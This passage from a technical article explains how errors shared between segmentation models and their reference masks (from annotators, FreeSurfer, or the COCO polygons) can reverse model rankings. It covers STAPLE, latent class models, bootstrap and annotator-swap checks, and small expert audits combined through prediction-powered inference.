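| Dice against the truth | 0.947 | 0.943 |
| Measured error | 5.9% | 6.1% |
| Dice against the reference | 0.743 | 0.759 |

The tight model is better on both true measures and on measured error, but its measured Dice score is lower. When the Dice score is D, a surplus pixel lowers it by an amount proportional to D, and a missed pixel lowers it by an amount proportional to 2 − D. These amounts are nearly equal when D is close to 1. Errors in the reference lower D, which reduces the penalty for surplus pixels and increases the penalty for missed ones. The effect is strongest for small objects, where stray marks make up much of the reference, and should be weaker when people trace outlines.

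### Maps checked against imperfect ground data

Foody (2010) studied the same problem in maps of land-cover change, which researchers check against reference labels. With a reference that had 10% error, a map's measured recall was 18.5% too low if the map's errors and the reference's errors were independent, and 12.3% too high if they were correlated.

Foody (2024), in *Ground Truth in Classification Accuracy Assessment*, simulated a classifier that labels 85% of each class correctly and took the reference's error rates from published water maps. In one scenario, water covers 3% of the ground, and the reference misses under 4% of that water and makes almost no other errors. Even with this very good reference, the classifier's apparent recall rose from 85% to over 88% when its errors were correlated with the reference's. In all three scenarios, correlated errors raised all four accuracy measures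 that Foody computed.

Independent errors distort the scores much more when a class is rare. As the class gets rarer, the apparent recall of the same classifier falls from 85% towards 15%, because almost everything the reference marks is then a false mark, and the classifier marks 15% of those by chance. F1, or Dice, came out slightly too high for the rarest classes, so it departs from the simple rule here too.

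Foody explains that errors in a map and its reference tend to be correlated when both come from a similar process, such as when people make the reference by labeling a sharper image of the same ground. The errors are more likely to be independent when someone visits the site to check. The same applies to segmentation, where most masks of medical images come from people who look at the same scan as the model, so their errors tend to be correlated with the model's.

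Foody (2023) adds in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* that correlated errors can raise or lower a score, depending on how strong the correlation is. The error formula puts the measured error below the true error when c is greater than e/2, that is, when the model repeats more than half of the reference's errors. A weaker overlap leaves the score too low but can still reverse a ranking, because a ranking depends on the difference in overlap between the models.

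If someone knows e and the errors are independent, the true error is easy to recover:

m = (measured error − e) / (1 − 2e)

For G this gives (0.086 − 0.05) / 0.9 = 0.04, which is correct. For H it gives 0, so the worse model appears perfect. Foody points out that corrections for correlated errors also exist. In the notation used here, they need a value for c, which can't be determined from the masks alone.

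### Why agreement can't reveal a shared error

Suppose the images are misleading on 5% of the pixels because of shadows, glare or blurred edges. Every source labels what the image appears to show, except for random slips on 5% of the pixels. Each source is then wrong on 9.5% of the pixels (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.95 × 0.05). The masks have exactly the same statistics as masks from sources who slip on 5% of the pixels in images that aren't misleading.

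No calculation on the masks can tell these two situations apart. An analysis that assumes independent errors will fit the data very well and give an error rate of 5% for each source. Its estimate of the true mask will match the misleading appearance, and adding sources will only increase its confidence in that estimate. A model that reproduces the appearance will score almost perfectly, while a model that isn't misled by the shadows will seem to be wrong on about 5% of the pixels.

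#### Medical tests without a gold standard

Medical statisticians met this problem with diagnostic tests. When they have no "gold standard", meaning no certain way to tell who has a disease, they use latent class models to estimate the accuracy of several imperfect tests from the pattern of results. These models treat the patient's true state as an unknown to be estimated, as STAPLE does with the true mask, and the simplest versions also assume that the tests err independently. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons why this assumption often fails. Tests may measure the same substance in the blood, or all of them may miss mild cases. Annotators likewise look at the same pixels, and all of them may miss faint edges.

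*Insights into latent class analysis of diagnostic test performance* (2007) works out the estimates for three tests in closed form and concludes that they "clearly have no basis" when independence fails. The invented example shows why. Let J be a source's sensitivity plus its specificity minus 1, so that a perfect source has J = 1 and a random one has J = 0. Under independence, the covariance of two sources' marks (the share of pixels that both mark, minus the product of their separate shares) is proportional to the product of their J values. The quality of A relative to C is therefore

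J_A / J_C = covariance(A, B) / covariance(C, B)

For A and B the covariance is 0.24 − 0.24 × 0.24 = 0.1824, and for C and B it is 0.18 − 0.18 × 0.24 = 0.1368, so the ratio is 1.33. This matches STAPLE's estimate that A is perfect and C has a sensitivity of 0.75. The true ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06. In effect, the formula compares A and C by their covariance with B, which has the same shadow as A.

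Three sources don't provide enough data to add a term for the dependence between A and B. They produce only eight patterns of marks, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data contain seven independent numbers. The model with independent errors already has seven unknowns: three sensitivities, three specificities and the size of the object. Schoneberg, Kreienbrock and Campe (2021), in *An Iterative, Frequentist Approach for Latent Class Analysis*, had the same problem with veterinary tests and found that the extended model had no unique solution.

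Four sources give 15 numbers for 9 unknowns, so independence can be partly tested. *Accuracy of p53 Codon 72 Polymorphism Status Determined by Multiple Laboratory Methods*, a study of tests for a common gene variant, found no convincing evidence of correlated errors between laboratory methods. Independence is more plausible there than for people tracing the same blurred edge. A test for independence also can't detect the misleading images described above, because the sources' errors really are independent when measured against the false appearance instead of the truth.

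Even with more tests, it is hard to identify the kind of dependence between them. Albert and Dodd (2004) compared different models of the dependence in *A Cautionary Note on the Robustness of Latent Class Models*. According to a National Institutes of Health summary, the accuracy estimates changed with the chosen model, and it was nearly impossible to tell from the data which model was right. *Latent Class Analysis*, a review of tests for the parasitic disease schistosomiasis, reports that this difficulty persists with up to ten tests, and few segmentation projects have more than ten sources. Albert and Dodd also found that the choice of model hardly affected the estimates when even a small percentage of patients had a gold-standard result.

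Shared errors don't make a single annotator a safer reference than several. A simulation study, *Estimating sensitivity and specificity of diagnostic tests using latent class models*, found that wrongly assuming the tests' errors were independent biased the estimates, but treating one imperfect test as perfect was much worse.

#### Networks that model the annotators

Some neural networks estimate the true mask and each annotator's mistakes together, and they have the same ambiguity. In the network by Zhang and colleagues, one part predicts the true mask from the image, and the other predicts, for every pixel, how likely each annotator is to confuse one class with another. Training adjusts both parts until their combination reproduces the annotators' masks.

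Zhang and colleagues note that this fit alone can't separate the noise from the truth, because many combinations of the two reproduce the masks equally well. One of these swaps object and background, an error STAPLE can also make. They therefore start training by assuming the annotators are reliable, then add a penalty that favours treating them as being as unreliable as the data allow.

Their theorem about when this recovers the annotators' true error rates requires that, at each pixel, a label be more likely to be given when it is correct than when another class is, averaged over the annotators. If every annotator mislabels a shadow, the chance of a correct label there is zero and the condition fails. With more than two classes, this condition is weaker than the one they give for a majority vote, but with only object and background the two are identical.

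The method worked well in Zhang and colleagues' tests. On multiple sclerosis lesions with simulated annotators, it reached a Dice of 0.68, compared with 0.55 for a network trained on STAPLE masks and 0.79 for a version given the annotators' true error rates. The researchers made the simulated annotators' masks by adding different faults to the original masks, such as drawing too wide or too tight, and they scored the network against the originals. The lung nodule data had no such originals, so they scored the network against a STAPLE fusion of the same four radiologists' masks used to train it. That test can't show whether the network learned a mistake the radiologists shared.

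Zhang, Tanno and colleagues (2023), in *Learning from multiple annotators for medical image segmentation*, extended the earlier work with a new dataset in which three radiologists marked the lesions and an expert produced the consensus label. They still assumed independent annotators, but they renamed the network's target from the true segmentation to the "expert consensus label", which is more accurate. *Learning to Segment from Noisy Annotations* (2023) describes removing bias without any reference as "almost impossible", and its method needs a small set of carefully checked masks.

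### Six CT models and four votes

A comparison of six CT models by Giebeler and colleagues shows that models can share errors too. They ran the models on 18 chest scans and compared 24 structures: nine vertebrae, eight ribs, five lung lobes, the heart and the breastbone. The models agreed very well on the lungs, where each model's Dice with the region that all six had marked was above 0.95. For the vertebrae, it ranged from 0 to 0.95.

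Visual inspection showed that most of the disagreement on ribs and vertebrae came from four models: TotalSegmentator 1.5, TotalSegmentator 2.6, Auto3DSeg and MultiTalent. Their segmentations included parts of neighbouring ribs or vertebrae, merged several vertebrae into one, or gave a vertebra the wrong number. All four were trained on the TotalSegmentator dataset, whose vertebra labels have known faults, and Giebeler and colleagues think these faults are the likely cause.

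The other two models, MOOSE and CADS, made no drastic errors on the vertebrae. When Giebeler and colleagues compared just these two, each had a Dice above 0.90 with the part that both had marked. This method gives slightly higher scores than comparing the models directly, but the reported volumes imply that the Dice between the two was at least 0.85. Their agreement isn't fully independent evidence. MOOSE had trained on separate data, but CADS had used a corrected version of the TotalSegmentator labels. However, one of the paper's captions describes both models as not relying on that dataset.

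Nobody computed a majority vote of the six models, but the reported errors suggest that it would have penalized MOOSE for marking the ribs correctly. A pixel needs four of the six votes, so the four models with common training data decide the result whenever they agree. All four left a gap between the ribs and the spine, where MOOSE included the whole joint and CADS included part of it. The majority vote would have kept the gap, and the four models would have lost no points for it.

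The vote would have done better on errors that differ between the four models. In one scan, TotalSegmentator 2.6 merged several vertebrae under the label of the eighth thoracic vertebra, while the other three models included only parts of the neighbouring vertebrae. The other models would have outvoted a mistake made by only one or two, but any part that all four wrongly included would have entered the reference. Models with the same training data therefore don't always make the same errors. On the breastbone, MultiTalent even agreed more closely with MOOSE than with the models that shared its training data.

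Giebeler and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't detect an error made by all the models. They consider this less important for choosing the best of the six, since every candidate would then be wrong. This is reasonable because errors shared by all six don't change their order, but errors shared by four of them can put a worse model first. Giebeler and colleagues decided against using STAPLE partly because it assumes independent errors, but they plan to add it in a larger study. That study should probably count the four models as one voter, or at least report results with them counted both separately and as one.

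### Brain models that copy their reference

The brain MRI study by Valabregue and colleagues contains a real reversal, which occurs because FreeSurfer tends to include part of the claustrum in the putamen. They scored five models on the putamen in two datasets, one with reference masks drawn by hand and the other with masks made by FreeSurfer.

| Model | Source of its training labels | Dice against manual masks | Dice against FreeSurfer masks |
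|---|---|---|---|
| SIAM | Six checked and corrected templates | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| FastSurfer | FreeSurfer | 0.879 | 0.880 |
| GOUHFI | FastSurfer | 0.877 | 0.880 |
| SuperSynth | FreeSurfer-derived templates | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| SynthSeg | Mostly FreeSurfer-derived templates | 0.851 | 0.892 |

Apart from one tie, the order of the models is reversed. SIAM is best against the manual masks and worst against FreeSurfer's, and SynthSeg is the other way round. The gaps are only a few points and the two datasets contain different people, but the images support the explanation. In the examples that Valabregue and colleagues show, SIAM and the manual masks leave out the claustrum, while the FreeSurfer masks and the other models include part of it.

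The second dataset, Mindboggle, is known as a manually labelled dataset. According to Valabregue and colleagues, the manual work was mainly on dividing up the cortex, and the masks of the deep structures came straight from FreeSurfer. A researcher who assumed those masks were manual would conclude that SynthSeg segmented the putamen best.

The first dataset isn't entirely neutral either. Valabregue and colleagues made the putamen labels for most of SIAM's templates with a program called AssemblyNet, which was trained on an extended version of the same manual dataset. SIAM may therefore have learned some of the conventions against which it scored 0.902. This can't fully explain its lead on the putamen, because AssemblyNet also supplied the thalamus labels, and SIAM came last of the five on the thalamus against the manual masks. The claustrum is also a separate structure under any convention.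 Still, the size of SIAM's lead on the putamen is less certain than its direction.

On cortical grey matter, FastSurfer closely reproduces the masks of FreeSurfer, the program it was trained to imitate. On scans from the Human Connectome Project, its Dice with FreeSurfer's masks was 0.967, higher than the 0.934 between its own results on two scans of the same people. This suggests that both programs respond in the same way to the quirks of a particular image. On very high-resolution scans whose masks people had extensively corrected, FastSurfer's Dice fell to 0.731, but much of that drop may come from the unfamiliar scanner rather than from errors copied from FreeSurfer.

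### Training and test labels from the same hands

A model probably comes to share errors with its reference most often when a team labels a collection of images, sets some aside at random for testing, and trains the model on the rest. The same people, following the same instructions, have then produced both the training labels and the reference.

The model has never seen the test labels, so it can share only the errors that it could predict from an image. It can't predict where an annotator's hand will slip, so slips in the test labels are roughly independent of the model's errors. But it can learn a consistent habit. If the annotators always draw one pixel outside the edge, a model that does the same is scored as correct, while a model that finds the true edge loses points.

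If 3 points of the reference's 5% error come from the annotators' habits and 2 from slips, a model that learned all the habits would have a c of about 0.03. Model H could be such a model, and G could be a better one trained on other people's labels. A random split therefore puts models like G at a disadvantage. When a project compares a model trained on its own data with a general-purpose one, its own model may score higher because it has learned the annotators' habits.

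#### Which training errors models learn

Vorontsov and Kadoury (2021) tested how far models pick up errors from their training labels. In *Label noise in segmentation networks*, they damaged the training masks of brain tumours on MRI in various ways and trained four kinds of network on them.

| Damage to the training masks | Fall in Dice |
|---|---|
| Small random distortion of each outline | None measurable |
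| Unrealistically large random distortion | 4–6% |
| Random rectangle cut out, from nothing to the whole tumour | None |
| Left side of every tumour cut off, about half its area | 5–8% |
| Every mask shifted by 5 pixels | About 10% |
| Every mask shifted by 30 pixels | About 53% (27% for one network) |

Random errors did little harm because the wrong outlines still averaged out to the right one. Consistent errors did much more harm, but the networks didn't fully learn every one of them. A network that had learned to mark only half of each tumour would have had a Dice of about 0.67 with the whole tumour, a far larger fall than the observed 5–8%. A shift seems easier to learn than a rule to leave out the left side.

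Vorontsov and Kadoury damaged only the training masks and tested on the original ones. If they had also shifted the test masks by 5 pixels, a network that had learned the shift would have scored as well as the network trained on clean masks did on the original test masks. The score of the network trained on clean masks would have dropped by about 10%, because shifting the reference lowers the score as much as shifting the prediction does. The table shows the harm only because the test masks didn't contain the same error.

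Newer studies have kept this design. In *Detecting and Refurbishing Ground Truth Errors During Training*, Islam, Ruijsink and colleagues (2026) used 500 heart ultrasound images and added errors to the training and validation masks, but not the test masks. Random errors had surprisingly little effect on a standard network. Systematic errors, such as shrinking the outlines or merging the heart muscle with the chamber it surrounds, had a larger effect, though the network was robust to moderate amounts.

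Islam and colleagues also tried to repair suspicious training masks by replacing them with the network's own predictions. When 12.5% of the masks had shrunken outlines, the repair raised the Dice between the damaged masks and the originals from 0.52 to 0.87. When half of the masks had shrunken outlines, the Dice rose only to 0.54, presumably because the network had learned the error and reproduced it. They call their high error rates a worst case, since annotation errors typically affect less than 10% of the data. This may be true of blunders such as a merged label, but a habit of drawing outlines too wide can affect every mask an annotator makes.

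*Benchmarking Geospatial Foundation Models under Calibrated Label Errors* (Saif, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest of these experiments, with about 10,000 training runs on ten datasets of satellite and aerial images. It compares four kinds of error, adjusted so that the damaged labels were equally far from the clean ones: labels offset in a random direction, coarse labels, loosely drawn outlines and missing objects. Random offsets did the least harm on all nine datasets that had all four kinds. This fits the result for shifted tumours, because an offset is a random error when its direction changes from image to image and a systematic error when it stays constant.

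For five datasets, Saif and colleagues also trained models on a real inferior label, such as an older and coarser land-cover map of the same ground. On four of the five, this hurt performance more than training on simulated coarse labels did, partly because the real labels were often worse. For clouds, the real labels had a mean IoU of 0.33 with the expert labels, compared with about 0.70 for the simulated ones. When Saif and colleagues accounted for this on one of the land-cover datasets, the difference almost disappeared.

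Saif and colleagues also found that errors in the training labels hardly changed the order of the models. On the two datasets where they compared nine pretrained networks, the rankings after training on clean and on damaged labels had correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. They computed both rankings on clean test labels, which few projects with imperfect annotations have. However, they chose when to stop training by the score on damaged validation labels, as such a project would have to. That step can favour the version of a model that best reproduces the labels' errors.

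The training studies don't show how often a reference that shares the training labels' errors puts the worse model first. Saif and colleagues have most of what is needed to find out, because six of their datasets have both a good and a poor label for the same pixels. Scoring models trained on each kind of label against both the good and the poor test labels would show how often the ranking changes.

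## Testing whether a ranking holds before reporting it

Most evaluators have no clean test labels, so they can't measure whether a shared error has put the worse model first. They can still check whether a ranking depends on the choice of reference, with only some extra computation on the annotations they already have. If the ranking changes, an expert can often decide between the models by looking at a few well-chosen pixels.

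### Recomputing the ranking

The evaluator scores the models against each source alone, then against each combination of sources, and once more with related sources counted as one. In the invented example, this gives the following Dice scores.

| Reference | Model X | Model Y | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone, or B alone | 0.909 | 1.000 | Y |
| C alone | 0.947 | 0.857 | X |
| Majority vote, or STAPLE | 0.909 | 1.000 | Y |
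| Pixels that all three marked | 0.947 | 0.857 | X |
| Mean over A, B and C | 0.922 | 0.952 | Y |
| Mean with A and B as one source | 0.928 | 0.929 | Neither |

The number of rows Y wins doesn't justify ranking it first, because A, B, the majority vote and STAPLE all include the same shadow and so repeat one piece of evidence. The provenance table shows that A and B both began as P's draft, and counting them as one source removes Y's lead. An evaluator who doesn't know which sources are related can leave out each one in turn. Leaving out A or B gives the same near-tie, while leaving out C gives Y a lead of 0.091. Y's lead therefore depends on including both A and B, which is a good reason to look into how they were made.

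With more than two models, Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It compares the order of every pair of models in the two rankings:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / (all pairs)

Kendall's tau is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed rankings. Five models form ten pairs, so if two rankings differ only by a swap of two neighbours, nine pairs agree, one disagrees, and tau is (9 − 1) / 10 = 0.8. A tau below 1 may reflect only a swap between two models with almost equal scores, so the gaps between scores are worth checking too.

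The evaluator can also vary the score, for example by adding the Hausdorff distance to Dice. Adding IoU instead checks very little. *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation* gives Dice and IoU as an example of a redundant pair, and mentions three competitions whose organisers unknowingly ranked the entrants on two versions of one metric.

### Resampling whole images

A ranking can also depend on which images happened to be in the test set. The usual check is the bootstrap, in which the evaluator draws n images at random with replacement from the n test images and recomputes the ranking. After 1,000 such draws, the evaluator counts how often each model came first. *Methods and open-source toolkit for analyzing and visualizing challenge results* (Wiesenfarth, Reinke and colleagues, 2021) provides free software for this and shows why it matters with two simulated competitions.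 Five algorithms really differed in one, while in the other all the scores came from the same distribution, so any differences were due to chance. Both competitions produced the same ranking, but the ranking stayed the same across draws only in the first.

The draws must consist of whole images, not pixels, because errors on neighbouring pixels occur together. Suppose Y is slightly better than X on 19 of 20 test images but completely misses a large object in the last one, so X is ahead overall. If the evaluator resampled the million or so pixels, every draw would contain about the same share of the missed object, and X would win every time. Resampling images leaves out the last image in about 36% of draws, and Y wins those, which shows that X's lead depends on a single image.

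When several images come from the same patient, the evaluator should sample by patient rather than by image. The 18 chest scans on which Giebeler and colleagues compared six CT models came from only four people, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the models would rank on other patients.

Small test sets give imprecise scores. El Jurdi and Colliot (2022), in *How precise are performance estimates for typical medical image segmentation tasks?*, calculate that with 20 images and a standard deviation of 10 Dice points, the confidence interval for a model's mean Dice is about 8 points wide. *Confidence Intervals for Performance Estimates in Brain MRI Segmentation* (2023) reports that an interval 1 point wide takes 100 to 200 images even when the standard deviation is about 3 points. Comparing two models on the same images usually takes fewer images, because a hard image lowers both scores,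 so their difference varies less than the scores themselves.

The bootstrap can't detect an error in the reference. If every test image had a shadow that A and B included, Y would come first in all 1,000 draws. Evaluators therefore need to vary the reference as well as the images.

### When a different annotator changes the order

Lampert, Stumpf and Gançarski (2013), in *An Empirical Study into Annotator Agreement, Ground Truth Estimation, and Algorithm Evaluation*, tested whether the ranking of methods depends on the reference. They ran four detection methods on each of four image problems. They ranked the methods against each annotator's mask, against votes with different thresholds, and against the outputs of STAPLE and two similar algorithms.

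| Problem | Annotators | Different rankings | Places that changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object boundaries in photographs | 5 | 3 | 2nd to 4th |
| Cracks in the ground, aerial image | 13 | 3 | 1st to 3rd |
| Landslides, satellite image | 5 | 1 | None |
| Blood vessels in the retina | 2 | 3 | 2nd to 4th |

For the cracks, nine of the 13 annotators' masks each gave the same ranking of the models, and the other four gave a different one. The majority vote's ranking matched the nine, and STAPLE's matched the four. A vote that kept only pixels marked by at least 75% of annotators gave a third ranking, with a different winner, that no single annotator's mask had produced. This is probably because annotators agreed mostly on dark cracks against light ground, so the strict vote kept only those, and the new winner was a simple filter that does well on them. Both groups of annotators included experts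 and novices, so the ranking didn't depend on expertise.

The method that came first under all the other references had been trained on part of the same image, using every pixel that any of the 13 annotators had marked. The other three methods were filters that had not been trained on the annotations. Some of the first method's lead may therefore come from having learned the annotators' habits, which also shaped the references.

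The order held for the landslides, where the annotators agreed best. Their pairwise Dice scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.86, compared with about 0.25 to 0.60 for the cracks. References that hardly differ can't reorder the methods by much. But A and B agree perfectly too, so a stable ranking shows only that the annotators' differences don't change the order. The study is also small, with a single aerial image of cracks, and gives no margin of error for the scores, so some of the swaps may be between methods that were nearly tied.

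*Why rankings of biomedical image analysis competitions should be interpreted with care* (Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 150 competitions held up to 2016 and recomputed the results of the segmentation competitions from 2015. In four tasks, several annotators had labelled the test images separately, which gave 13 pairs of annotators whose rankings could differ. The last column of the table comes from resampling the test images in 56 tasks.

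| Score | Pairs of annotators with different rankings | Lowest Kendall's tau | Tasks whose winner stayed first under resampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 15% | 0.78 | 21% |
| Hausdorff distance | 46% | −0.02 | 11% |
| Hausdorff distance without the largest 5% of distances | 62% | 0.07 | 9% |

Changing the annotator rarely changed the ranking with Dice, but often did with the distance scores. A tau near zero means that two annotators' rankings of the same algorithms were almost unrelated. However, ten of the 13 pairs come from one task with five annotators, so the middle columns mostly describe that task. The last column covers more tasks and is more worrying. Even with Dice, resampling changed the winner in about four tasks out of five, and the median test set in the survey had only 20 cases.

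The researchers also found that switching between the two Hausdorff scores could move the last of ten algorithms to first place. Some competitions averaged only the submitted results, so teams could gain by skipping hard images. Under that rule, a quarter of the 419 losing algorithms would have won if their teams had submitted only the most plausible masks. The simplest remedy is to score every missing mask as 0, as Wiesenfarth and colleagues do.

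### Redrawing the COCO benchmark

COCO (Common Objects in Context) is the standard benchmark for finding and outlining everyday objects in photographs. It has about 123,000 training and validation images and scores models by average precision (AP). A predicted mask counts as correct if it has the right category and its IoU with a reference mask reaches a threshold. AP combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of objects found, and averages the result over 80 categories and ten IoU thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95. The original annotators outlined each object as a polygon with a tool that couldn't cut holes, so the opening in a cup's handle is filled in on the reference masks.

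Zimmermann, Szeto and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking a Benchmark*, had up to 500 annotators at a time go through all these images again, keeping, changing or deleting the old masks and drawing tighter polygons. They then trained the same network on each set of masks and scored both trained versions on each set. The table gives the mask AP.

| Network trained on | Scored against the original masks | Scored against the new masks |
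|---|---|---|
| Original masks | 37.2 | 36.5 |
| New masks | 34.9 | 38.9 |

Each version scores higher on its own kind of mask, by 2.3 and 2.4 points, so a project with only one set of masks would choose the version that matches it. Zimmermann and colleagues don't consider either set of masks better, so the experiment can't show which version is better. It does show that a gap of 2 points on COCO may come entirely from differences in drawing style.

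The new masks got an AP of 41.7 when scored against the original ones as if they were a model's predictions. Strong models now score about 50 on the original masks. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the annotators, because AP is higher when a model's most confident predictions are its best ones, and annotations have no confidence scores. Still, models that beat a careful redrawing by this much have probably learned some of the original annotators' habits.

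Singh, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Object Detectors with COCO*, claimed that their new masks were better. They redrew the boundaries with the Segment Anything Model (SAM), the first version of Meta's general-purpose segmentation model. They also imported about 7,000 masks into the validation set, mostly from LVIS, a later and more careful annotation of the same photographs. Some of these replaced old masks, so the set grew by only about 4,000 objects. They inspected every redrawn mask in the validation set and corrected nearly 900. They then rescored fifty published models, all trained only on the original masks. These are the five with the highest original scores.

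| Model | AP, original masks | AP, refined masks |
|---|---|---|
| OneFormer InternImage-H | 52.0 | 59.7 |
| Cascade ViTDet-H | 51.0 | 56.7 |
| ViTDet-H | 50.2 | 55.9 |
| Cascade ViTDet-L | 50.0 | 55.4 |
| Mask2Former Swin-L | 49.7 | 56.4 |

Mask2Former moves from fifth to third, so Kendall's tau between the two rankings of these five models is 0.6. Among all fifty models, those that rose relative to the others were mostly from the same design family as Mask2Former and OneFormer, which draw sharper edges. The ViTDet models produce coarse boundaries, and the old polygons were coarse too.

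Some independent evidence supports the new order. Singh and colleagues cite SAM's developers, who found that human raters consistently preferred SAM's masks to those of a ViTDet model, although the ViTDet model scored higher on COCO. But SAM also drew the boundaries of the refined reference, and the researchers may have left its biases in place because they were judging masks it had already drawn. They acknowledge that SAM sometimes adds small stray pieces to a mask. None of the fifty models trained on SAM's masks, which limits the risk for this comparison. A newer model trained on them would have an advantage on the refined benchmark, much as Y has with A and B.

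*SAMRefiner* (2025) scores COCO models against LVIS annotations because the original COCO masks are inaccurate. *Sfumato Supervision* (2024) reports scores on both the original masks and a reference derived from LVIS, so readers can see whether the ranking changes.

RefCOCO is a benchmark that uses COCO images and asks a model to segment the object described by a phrase. Carion and colleagues attribute most of their SAM 3 Agent's low-scoring predictions on it to biases and errors in the reference annotations. The agent had not trained on that data, so it couldn't exploit its biases. *ResAgent* (2026) fine-tunes SAM to COCO's annotation style before scoring it on RefCOCO. This makes its scores easier to compare with those of other models trained on COCO, but a gain from the fine-tuning is not evidence of more accurate masks.

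### Auditing the pixels where two models differ

Recomputing a ranking can show that it is fragile, but not which model is better. That takes an expert audit, and the audit can be small. Where X and Y give a pixel the same label, they are both right or both wrong, so the difference between their error counts comes entirely from the pixels on which they disagree:

Y's wrong pixels − X's wrong pixels = (disputed pixels where X is right) − (disputed pixels where Y is right)

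In the invented example, an expert needs to judge only pixels 21 to 24. If all four are background, Y has four more wrong pixels than X. The expert doesn't have to outline the object or decide about pixels 19 and 20, where the annotators disagree but the models agree.

Dice needs more information, because its value depends on the size of the true object and on how many of the pixels that both models marked are correct. Suppose a tight model marks 100 pixels, all correct. A wide model marks the same 100 and another 10, and an expert finds that four of the 10 are object and six are background. The wide model therefore has two more wrong pixels than the tight one, whatever the rest of the image contains, but the order of their Dice scores depends on how much of the object both models missed.

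| | Tight model | Wide model |
|---|---|---|
| Dice if the object has 104 pixels | 0.980 | 0.972 |
| Dice if the object has 200 pixels | 0.667 | 0.671 |

If the expert agrees with the same model on every disputed pixel, that model also has the higher Dice, as X does here. Otherwise, ranking models by Dice requires the expert to outline the whole object on at least a sample of images.

A good audit uses a random sample of images. Giebeler and colleagues instead inspected the structures on which their six models agreed least, and a co-author trained in radiology reviewed selected findings. This is an efficient way to find faults, but the share of faults in such a sample can't be used to estimate how common they are overall.

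The expert should not have drawn or corrected any of the annotations, and should judge the disputed regions without seeing the annotators' masks or knowing which model produced which mask. The expert should also have a "can't tell" option. An expert looking at the same image might still make the same mistake as the annotators, such as taking a shadow for the object, so it helps to provide information the annotators lacked, like another kind of scan or a sharper photograph.

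Suppose the auditor judges 50 images in which the models differ and sides with X, the model with fewer wrong pixels, in 35 of them. A sign test gives the probability, P, of a split at least this uneven if each model were equally likely to win an image. Here P is about 0.007, which is strong evidence that X wins more often. The 95% confidence interval for X's share of wins is wide, roughly 56% to 81%. A smaller advantage is easy to miss with 50 images. If X won 60% of images in the long run, the test would give a P below 0.05 only about a quarter of the time.

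The sign test ignores the size of each win. X could be better by three pixels in 35 images and worse by 3,000 in the other 15. The evaluator should also report the average difference in wrong pixels, with an interval from resampling the audited images.

Audits can improve the annotations too. Lampert and colleagues suggest going back to the annotators with the places a detector marked and they didn't, since some may be real objects they missed.

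### Correcting a large comparison with a small audit

A comparison on 1,000 images with imperfect references is precise but may be biased, and an audit of a few dozen images is unbiased but imprecise. Prediction-powered inference is a statistical method for combining the two. For each image, let f be the difference between the two models' scores against the imperfect reference, and let y be the difference against an expert's mask. The estimate is

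(mean of f over the large set) + (mean of y − f over the audited images)

The second term estimates the average error from using the imperfect reference, and adding it removes that bias. On the invented image, X's mean score over A, B and C is about 0.03 below Y's, but its score against the truth is 0.09 above Y's, so the correction for that image is +0.12.

Suppose that on 1,000 images X minus Y is −0.030, with a standard error of 0.002. Taken alone, this would be overwhelming evidence for Y, at 15 standard errors from zero. A separate random sample of audited images gives a correction of +0.045, with a standard error of 0.010. The corrected difference is then

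−0.030 + 0.045 = +0.015

and its standard error is

√(0.002² + 0.010²) = 0.0102

The estimated difference is +0.015, with a 95% interval of −0.005 to +0.035. X is probably better, but the interval includes zero, so the comparison is undecided.

Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the audit. Scoring a million more images against the imperfect reference would leave the interval almost as wide. Auditing nearly twice as many images would narrow it enough to exclude zero, if the estimate stayed at +0.015.

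Unlike STAPLE, this method doesn't assume that errors are independent, because the audit measures the effect of any shared error. It does assume that the audited images are drawn at random from the same kind of images as the large set, and that the expert's masks are correct. Auditing only easy images, or only images from one hospital, would give the wrong correction.

The imperfect scores are useful only if they follow the expert's scores from image to image. If the audit covered 50 images, a standard error of 0.010 would mean that y − f had a standard deviation of about 0.07. If y had a standard deviation of 0.05, the 50 audited images alone would give a standard error of 0.007, and adding the other 1,000 would make the estimate less precise. A refinement multiplies f by a weight in both terms and estimates the best weight from the data. A weight of 0 ignores the imperfect scores, and a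 weight of 1 gives the formula above.

An audit takes less expert work when models are scored by the number of wrong pixels rather than by Dice, as long as the test images have objects of similar size. The expert then has to judge only the disputed pixels instead of outlining the whole object in each audited image.

### Scoring without any reference for the test images

Some methods estimate a model's accuracy without masks of the test images. They all make assumptions about errors, and some of these assumptions are harder to check than those behind a consensus mask.

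#### Reverse classification accuracy

In *Reverse Classification Accuracy*, Valindria, Lavdas and colleagues (2017) estimate the Dice of a model's predicted mask for a new image. They train a second segmentation method on that image alone, treating the predicted mask as correct, and run it on other images that have trusted masks. Their estimate is the highest Dice the second method gets on any of these images. The idea is that a method trained on a bad mask will score badly on all of them.

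The test used whole-body MRI scans of 35 volunteers, with 15 labelled structures each. The best version warped the new image and its mask onto each trusted image. Its estimates had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the real Dice scores and an average error of 0.05 to 0.07. A version that used a small neural network instead had an average error above 0.2. Estimates of boundary distances had correlations of only 0.19 and 0.02 with the real values.

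An error of 0.05 is small enough to detect a failed segmentation but larger than the typical gap between two good models. The errors may average out over many images, but only if the method doesn't consistently favor one model over the other.

When Valindria and colleagues deliberately weakened their segmentation model, the method detected the bad masks of most organs but not of the bladder. The bladder is so bright in one type of scan that the second method apparently learned what to look for even from a poor mask, and then did well on at least one trusted image. Similarly, a method trained on Y's mask might mark shadows on the trusted images too, but could still get a high score from a single trusted image without a shadow. Y would also have an advantage if the trusted masks included shadows. The method therefore assumes that an error in a mask carries over to every trusted image, and that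 the trusted masks don't contain the same error.

#### Predicted quality scores

Other researchers train a network to predict the Dice score from an image and a mask. In *Towards Ground-truth-free Evaluation of Any Segmentation in Medical Images*, Senbi, Huang and colleagues (2024) trained one on the output of three versions of SAM, using Dice scores against the masks in public medical datasets as the targets. They propose several uses for it, including ranking segmentation models by their average predicted score.

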